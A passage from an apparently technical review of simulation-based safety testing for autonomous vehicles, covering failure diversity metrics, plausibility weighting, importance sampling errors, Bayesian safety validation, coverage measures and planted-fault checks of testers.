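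Unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from 3.9% to 0.13%. The average smallest time to collision (0.582 to 0.577 seconds) and the average distance between candidate paths (2.77 to 2.71 metres) barely changed, so the remaining attacks were about as close and as varied as before. This is a better outcome than FREA's steep drop in collisions.

However, the counts match 32 candidate paths for each of the study's 480 scenes. Since 382 of those scenes formed the training set, the test probably included scenes that the generator had trained on. The counts also cover all candidates, whereas the tester picks the ones most likely to cause a crash, which are presumably unsolvable more often. An expert that knows the future can also avoid crashes that no real driver could.

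### Measuring variety

Avoidable crashes can still all be alike. In a version of the crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians, AST returned the 25 failures Corso and colleagues had asked for, but in all 25 a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

To discourage repetition, they gave each new failure a bonus for differing from the best failures found so far. They divide each path into $n$ segments, take the centre $c_i$ of each, and compute

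$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_i^{(1)} - c_i^{(2)} \rVert .$$

If two paths have three segments whose centres lie 0, 1 and 2 metres apart, their dissimilarity is 1 metre. With the bonus, and the same number of search iterations, the 25 failures looked like this:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian approached the car | 25 | 15 |
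| Car braked too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car followed the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the failures now pointed to possible weaknesses in the driving policy. The pedestrian was still at fault in most failures, because this reward did not depend on who was to blame. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left a combined reward for future work.

The distance between paths is also a crude measure. Two pedestrians who walk along the same line at different steady speeds score about zero for dissimilarity, though the car may avoid one and hit the other. Wu and colleagues use several measures to catch such differences, including the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences of actions differ, and dynamic time warping, which compares how the vehicles' relative positions, speeds and accelerations change over a run. Dynamic time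 warping stretches or compresses time to line up the two runs, so the same manoeuvre performed half a second later still counts as similar.

Counting repeated scenarios can change the measured variety. Suppose a tester produces 100 runs of five actions each. Ninety-eight are identical, and the other two differ from them and from each other in every action. The average Hamming distance among the three distinct sequences is 5, the highest possible. The average over all pairs of the 100 runs is 0.2, which better reflects what the engineer receives.

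A usable measure should therefore average over the failures as the tester actually produced them, repeats included:

$$\text{variety} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_m$ are the confirmed, avoidable failures and $d$ is a distance that includes the response of the system under test. Leaving out safe runs stops a tester from earning credit for harmless novelty. Including the response matters because different surroundings can have the same effect, as with the drone tests in which varied box layouts led to similar flight paths. Even so, a hundred different-looking crashes may come from a single bug, which engineers will discover only when they fix it and run the scenarios again.

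### One combined reward or several

A tester that pursues several kinds of failure at once might find a wider range of failures. Wu and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator on Interfuser, a neural network that drives using cameras and a laser scanner. They chose five requirements: keep a safe distance, keep enough time to collision, finish the route on time, drive smoothly, and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Each tester controlled two vehicles and tried to make Interfuser break two requirements in the same run.

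The single-objective tester learns from the average of the two rewards. The multi-objective tester keeps a separate value for each requirement and draws random weights at the start of each run. With weights of 0.9 for distance and 0.1 for smoothness, it mostly acts to get close to the car, while reversing them makes it mostly act to make the car jerk. A single network takes the weights as an input and learns to act on any combination.

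Wu and colleagues compared the testers on every combination of the ten requirement pairs and six roads, including a highway, a junction and a damaged road. Each tester trained for 1,200 runs on each combination and then produced 100 runs for evaluation. The table gives the overall averages, with severity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Multi-objective | Single-objective | Size of difference |
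|---|---:|---:|---|
| Runs that broke a given requirement | 59.5% | 56.1% | Negligible |
| Runs that broke both requirements | 32.3% | 27.2% | Negligible |
| Runs with a collision | 45.2% | 43.8% | Not significant |
| Severity, one requirement | 0.543 | 0.586 | Small |
| Severity, both requirements | 0.543 | 0.568 | Negligible |

The multi-objective tester caused slightly more violations, but the single-objective tester's violations were slightly more severe. The differences in variety were much larger. A randomly chosen result from the multi-objective tester had a higher Hamming distance than one from the single-objective tester 90% of the time when repeated sequences were included, and 65% of the time when only distinct sequences were compared. On dynamic time warping, it was higher 81% of the time. The multi-objective tester also scored higher on every measure of variety on each of the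 six roads.

Much of this advantage in variety probably comes from the random weights, which give the tester a different aim in every run. But Wu and colleagues computed variety mostly over all runs, including those without a violation, so part of the advantage may come from varied but harmless traffic.

The averages also hide large differences between pairs of requirements. The odds of a collision were 12 to 13 times higher for the multi-objective tester when it attacked speed matching and either smoothness or route completion. For the other eight pairs, the differences were small or could be due to chance.

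Many of the violations are not dangerous. An average distance of less than 5 metres to another vehicle counts as a violation of the safe distance, although cars in neighbouring lanes are often closer than that. Any departure from the permitted speed range also counts as a violation. Only Interfuser was tested, and 100 runs from one trained tester don't show how much the result would change if the tester were retrained.

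### Plausible or damaging

Testers also need a reason to prefer events that could happen on a real road. The usual method subtracts points for unlikely behaviour. If an engineer also wants severe crashes, the score for a scenario $\mathbf{x}$ might be

$$\text{damage}(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda \log p(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of being improbable. Suppose a pedestrian who walks slightly fast leads to an impact at 4 metres per second and has a log-probability of −10, while one who sprints leads to an impact at 11 metres per second and has a log-probability of −40. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 3 and 7, so the tester prefers the sprint. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are −1 and −9, and it prefers the walk. The order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.23, and the engineer has no objective way to decide which side of that value is right.

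AST avoids the choice by ranking failures by probability alone, so its reward is higher for a touch at walking pace than for a slightly less likely fatal collision. Mei and colleagues multiply the probability of the attacking vehicle's path by the probability of a collision, which is equivalent to adding the two logarithms with equal weight. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with human-driving priors, the tester produced a third fewer collisions when it was given a preference for natural behaviour. An engineer who doesn't want to choose $\lambda$ in advance can keep the most severe failure found at each level of probability and decide afterwards which ones are worth fixing.

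All of this depends on the probabilities being sensible. At the crosswalk, each sensor error is drawn from a bell curve independently of the one before, so fifty errors of one standard deviation in the same direction are exactly as likely as fifty that alternate between left and right. Errors in the same direction create a steady bias that can hide a pedestrian's true position, while alternating errors mostly average out. Real sensors often have steady biases, so the tester may rank a realistic failure far too low. Mei and colleagues also point out that the other vehicle's path can be rational for that vehicle and still leave the car under test no way to avoid a failure, so plausible behaviour doesn't guarantee a fair test.

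### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A spurious failure happens in the simulator but would not happen in reality. For example, a collision box that extends beyond the visible car would make the simulator record a close pass as a crash. Such errors may be rare, but they matter more as the system under test improves. If a simulator bug causes a false collision once in 10,000 runs and the car really fails once in a million, about 99 of every 100 collisions are false. A tester rewarded for collisions will increase that share if the bug is easier to trigger than a real fault.

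Learned simulators add another risk because they may predict well on average but badly in particular situations. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations in world models, the kind of network DreamTest uses to predict runs. They allowed only starting conditions and actions that the original environment accepts, so every error they found came from valid input.

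The researchers tested their method, BasinLens, mainly on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a goal from one of 12,016 possible starts. BasinLens combines Bayesian optimisation with changes to one setting at a time, such as the agent's position. Each search could try 64 starts and succeeded if it found one where the model's prediction error exceeded a high threshold. BasinLens succeeded in 54.7% of attempts, Bayesian optimisation alone in 40.6%, and random search in 10.9%. The difference between BasinLens and Bayesian optimisation could be due to chance on this measure, but both were clearly better than random search.

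Shi and colleagues then checked whether the errors persisted with new random seeds. The selected starts had an average error score of 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the default start. In a separate check, starts one step away from the worst cases averaged 1.25, compared with 0.55 for those around randomly chosen cases, so the errors covered whole regions of similar starts. In a maze task, changing only the starting position raised the error in the predicted future position from 13 to 89 pixels. Another model failed to predict that an agent would pass through an opening in a wall.

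Shi and colleagues used small robot, maze and video-game tasks, and they measured prediction errors rather than false failures of a system under test. Still, a tester that used such a model as its simulator could easily blame a robot's controller for a collision that the model had wrongly predicted. Rerunning the scenario in the model with new seeds, or trying similar scenarios, would not reveal the mistake, because such errors persist under both checks. An engineer has to repeat the scenario in the original simulator, as DreamTest does. Exposing a fault in that simulator would still require a second simulator or a physical test.

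### Why a count of failures is not a ranking

Corso and colleagues' two searches on the four-agent crosswalk each found 25 failures, but a car caused none of the failures in one search and ten in the other. In the FREA experiment, ranking the testers by collisions puts the one most willing to trap the car first and the one designed to leave it an escape last.

Failure counts also depend on what the testers are allowed to do and how easily the system fails. A stand-in system that crashes in a third of ordinary runs will produce a high count for almost any tester. *Teach-to-Crash* aims for a high failure rate, high criticality and high diversity within a fixed budget. These goals are a better basis for comparison than counts alone, but a tester could still meet all three with unavoidable crashes, so the paper also reports the share that were avoidable.

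A comparison of methods should report how many failures were confirmed, what share of them were avoidable, and how avoidability was tested. It should also report how severe, probable and varied the failures were. It should state the budget, including training runs and computing time, and give the results of random testing under the same limits. Every method should use the same failure detector, because MORLOT's apparent win over random testing came entirely from a difference in detection.

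## What does a search that finds nothing show?

When a tester uses up its budget without finding a failure, the system may be safe, or the tester may be too weak to find its faults. At the junction that Wang and colleagues studied, the cross-entropy method never made the car hit a vehicle coming from the south, but a diffusion model caused that collision in a fifth of its runs. An engineer who tried only the cross-entropy method might have concluded that the car was safe there. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, call search-based testers best-effort methods and point out that almost none of them support a conclusion when they find nothing.

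### What clean random runs establish

Random testing is slow to find failures, but a clean result has a definite meaning. The earlier formula for the number of runs an engineer needs also works in reverse. After $n$ clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten thousand runs without a failure are evidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that fails at that rate would still pass all ten thousand runs about one time in twenty. Medical researchers call this estimate the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed anyone.

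In their survey, Corso and colleagues give a more general bound for the same situation, Hoeffding's inequality. After 10,000 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the failure rate, about 45 times the limit from the rule of three.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 95% upper bound as a cautious estimate of the failure rate can backfire in later calculations. They prefer a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the engineer believed before testing. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. After 10,000 clean runs, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives half that. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend basing the prior on real information. For a car, that could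 be the record of earlier software versions, although a good record could make the estimate too low if the latest version introduced a fault.

The rule of three requires independent runs in which disturbances occur at their natural frequency. A learned tester meets neither condition, because it chooses each run based on earlier ones and is designed to favour dangerous disturbances. If it settles on a pedestrian sprinting from the left, 10,000 runs without a failure may all be versions of the same crossing. They might be stronger evidence of safety than random runs or much weaker, and we can't tell which from the number of runs alone.

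### Turning dangerous runs into a probability

Importance sampling can recover a probability from deliberately dangerous runs, provided that the tester draws its disturbances at random and records how likely each draw was. Suppose crossings come in three kinds, and a tester has learned to favour the sudden dash:

| Crossing | Natural frequency | Frequency in tests | Weight | Share ending in collision |
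|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 99.96% | about 50% | 2 | 0% |
| Pedestrian dashes | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 40% |
| Sensor drops out | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 300 | 50% |

The weight is the natural frequency divided by the test frequency. In 1,000 runs, the tester produces about 500 dashes and 200 collisions, so the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.00004,$$

or 4 in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the spread of the results, runs from about 3.5 to 4.5 in 100,000.

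The true rate is 19 in 100,000. Sensor dropouts cause most of the collisions, but the tester produces a dropout collision only once in a million runs. If the engineer repeated the experiment 2,000 times, about one repetition would include a dropout collision, and its weight of 300 would push that repetition's estimate to 30%. The average over many repetitions is correct, but nearly every individual estimate is almost five times too low.

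Corso and colleagues list large weights as a warning sign of a badly chosen sampling distribution. Here the warning almost never appears, because a weight of 300 occurs only when a dropout is sampled, and that is rare.

Arief, Bai and colleagues prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that this can happen even with a single bell curve. In their example, a system fails when a normally distributed disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is above a high threshold or below a low one, and the tester samples only around the high threshold. With thresholds of 4 and −3, the estimate settles near 3.2 in 100,000, although the true rate is 138 in 100,000. After 10,000 runs, the apparent standard error is only about 2% of the estimate. A tester sampling around 4 would draw a value below −3 less than once in 700 billion runs.

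An experiment with a balanced pendulum shows the same error in a learned tester. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) added random torques to a controller that lets the pendulum fall, to the left or right, about twice in 100,000 runs. A tester that learned one sampling policy usually found falls in only one direction. Over ten repetitions of 50,000 runs, its estimates of the probability of a fall averaged 51% too low and varied by only about 2 percentage points, so repeating the experiment would have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

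The tester learned both directions when it used two policies and updated each one only on the runs that it fit best. The average error fell to −4%. Engineers may not know how many policies a real system needs.

One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the natural distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unlikely run cannot distort the estimate as badly. But in the crosswalk example, 1,000 runs would include only 100 natural ones, which together have about a 3% chance of containing a dropout. Corso, Kim and colleagues found that this safeguard did not improve their results, possibly because the natural runs never produced a failure.

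Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to find a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability that a scenario falls in that region. If the classifier is poor, the region is too large and the bound is loose but still valid. This guarantee assumes that a more extreme version of any failure is also a failure. The assumption does not hold at the crosswalk, where a pedestrian who runs faster may get across before the car arrives.

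### Modelling the failure region

Bayesian safety validation uses simulator runs to build a map of where the system fails. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, designed it for simulators that report only pass or fail. It fits a Gaussian process, the statistical model used in Bayesian optimisation, to predict the probability of failure for every possible input. Each round then adds three runs:

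1. One where the model is most uncertain, to look for undiscovered failures.
2. One near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, where the predicted failure probability is about 0.5.
3. One drawn from the predicted failure region, with likely inputs chosen more often.

The first two choices initially favour likely inputs too, but this preference fades over the rounds. For a system that always responds to an input in the same way, the method finally lays a fine grid over the inputs and calculates

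$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\hat{g}(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)},$$

where $\hat{g}$ is 1 if the model predicts a failure at grid point $\mathbf{x}_i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate uses the model's predictions at 250,000 grid points, which require no further simulation.

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems with two inputs and known failure rates. The table shows the error after 999 runs. All three ways of choosing runs used the same Gaussian process, so the differences in error come from the choice of runs.

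| Problem | Bayesian safety validation | Uniform random inputs | Regular grid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Representative (shaped like a runway detector's failures) | 0.67% | 26% | 58% |
| Squares (two separate failure regions) | 0.73% | 17% | 26% |
| Mixture (three separate failure regions) | 0.12% | 4.9% | 0.28% |

On the first problem, sampling inputs at their natural frequency gave no estimate at all after 252,500 runs.

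The method can still miss a failure region. With 90 runs on Squares, a version that only refined boundaries was 94% off in estimating how often failures occur, because it concentrated on one of the two failure regions. The full method was 3.6% off. A version that only explored uncertain areas was 4.4% off, although only 4% of its runs were failures, compared with 30% for the full method. Finding more failures does not necessarily improve the estimate.

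Moss and colleagues also applied the method to a neural network that detects runways from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 ended in a missed detection, and the estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000. Nobody knows the true rate for this system, and Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on their assumptions about how aircraft approach the runway. At the time, a developer was using the method to supplement the US certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

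A grid with 500 values per input has 250,000 points for two inputs but about $10^{27}$ for ten, so problems with more inputs need a different way to calculate the estimate.

### Adapting the disturbances at each step

For long scenarios, an engineer can learn how to choose one disturbance at a time. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a network that looks at the current state $s_t$ and outputs a bell curve $q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ from which to draw the next disturbance. Such a sampling distribution is called a proposal. If $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the natural distribution, a run's weight is

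$$w = \frac{d(x_1 \mid s_1)}{q_\theta(x_1 \mid s_1)} \times \frac{d(x_2 \mid s_2)}{q_\theta(x_2 \mid s_2)} \times \cdots \times \frac{d(x_T \mid s_T)}{q_\theta(x_T \mid s_T)}.$$

Small differences between the network's probabilities and the natural ones multiply over the steps of a run. If the network makes each disturbance 10% more probable than it is in nature, a run of 200 steps has a weight of about 5 in a billion. Poorly trained proposals therefore produce very uneven weights.

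Learning the ideal proposal directly would require failures that the tester does not yet have. Delecki and colleagues replace the sharp line between pass and fail with a smooth curve, so that a near miss counts as a partial failure. The tester keeps a set of runs and generates a new candidate for each. It calculates an adjusted weight $\tilde{w}$, which is $w$ multiplied by the degree of failure, and replaces the old run with the new one with probability

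$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\tilde{w}_{\text{new}}}{\tilde{w}_{\text{old}}}\right).$$

It then updates the network to make the disturbances in the retained runs more probable, and repeats the process. The final estimate uses every run it generated, with the original weights and the strict definition of failure.

The table gives the average size of the error over ten repetitions of 50,000 runs.

| Problem | Steps | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random testing | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
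|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method again pushed in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. The state-dependent proposal pushed the pendulum further towards whichever side it was already leaning, so a single network covered falls to both sides. The state-dependent proposal's advantage is less certain for aircraft collision avoidance, where both methods' errors varied a lot between repetitions.

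The smallest errors are close to the limit of what the experiment could measure. Delecki and colleagues estimated the true rates from 10 million random runs. Only about 200 of these were pendulum failures, so the pendulum's true rate is itself uncertain by about 7%. The method also needs the simulator's state and a graded score. Because it uses a single bell curve at each step, it could miss a failure mode if two different disturbances led to failure from the same state.

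More recent work tries to cover several failure modes at once. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train several normalizing flows, which are neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its probabilities computable. The engineer does not have to supply failures or say how many modes there are. An exploratory component broadens the early search, and a term in the training objective pushes the flows apart. This term makes the flows less likely to all settle on one mode, but it cannot guarantee that they find every mode.

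A search can miss failure regions even when there are only two inputs. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes such a test problem with three failure regions. As failures become rarer, adaptive methods can easily overlook the third region, which biases the estimated failure probability.

### Measuring coverage

When engineers cannot estimate a failure probability, they can measure how much of the scenario space the tests covered. One measure places $n$ grid points a distance $\delta$ apart and finds the distance $d_j$ from each grid point to the nearest test:

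$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}.$$

Coverage is 1 if there is a test at every grid point and close to 0 if most grid points are far from any test. Low coverage shows that the tests leave large gaps, but an estimate can still be inaccurate when coverage is high. On Moss and colleagues' Representative problem, the regular grid had the highest coverage (0.774) and the largest error (58%), while Bayesian safety validation had the lowest coverage (0.638) and the smallest error.

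A search can't cover every combination of hundreds of inputs. If each of the crosswalk's 300 numbers could only be high or low, there would still be about $10^{90}$ combinations. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners name high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation of methods for estimating rare failures.

Engineers can instead measure coverage of the simulator's states, such as the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian. Some combinations may be impossible to reach, so coverage may never approach 1. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that stops testing when new runs add little coverage. But coverage also stops growing when a tester is stuck, so meeting the rule doesn't show that the search was thorough.

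Part-X also predicts results for the gaps between tests. It divides the input space into boxes, fits a Gaussian process to the robustness scores in each, and keeps dividing any box that it cannot confidently label as safe or failing. It then estimates what share of the space leads to failure, and it can also analyse runs from other testers. Its guarantees assume that the Gaussian processes fit well, so it could still miss a very small failure region between tests. The estimated share can also differ from the failure rate on the road, because sprinting pedestrians, for example, may occupy a tenth of the permitted range but hardly ever appear in real traffic.

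### Planting known faults

An engineer can check a tester more directly by giving it a system with faults she has planted. At the crosswalk, she could make the car ignore pedestrians whenever the sensor overstates their distance by a certain amount. Because she chooses the trigger, she can make the fault as rare as she likes and, in simple cases, calculate how often it should cause a collision. The tester should find the fault, and an estimator should also return roughly the right collision probability.

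The pendulum experiment works like a planted-fault test, because the researchers knew that the pendulum could fall both ways. The tester with one policy found only one of them. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports a similar problem at a four-way junction. Crashes with vehicles from the north were so much more common that they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed crashes with vehicles from the other roads. The researchers then trained a separate model for each road, a remedy that depends on knowing the categories in advance.

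The recovery rate makes an empty search easier to interpret. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the car has a serious fault, and the tester recovers 80% of comparable planted faults. If it then finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

If it recovers only 20% of planted faults, the chance falls only to 44%.

The engineer needs many planted faults to measure the recovery rate well. Even if a tester finds ten out of ten, the 95% lower confidence bound on its recovery rate is only 74%. The faults must also resemble real ones in how rare they are and how they arise. An obvious fault, such as brakes that never work, would make almost any tester look good. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones because engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.
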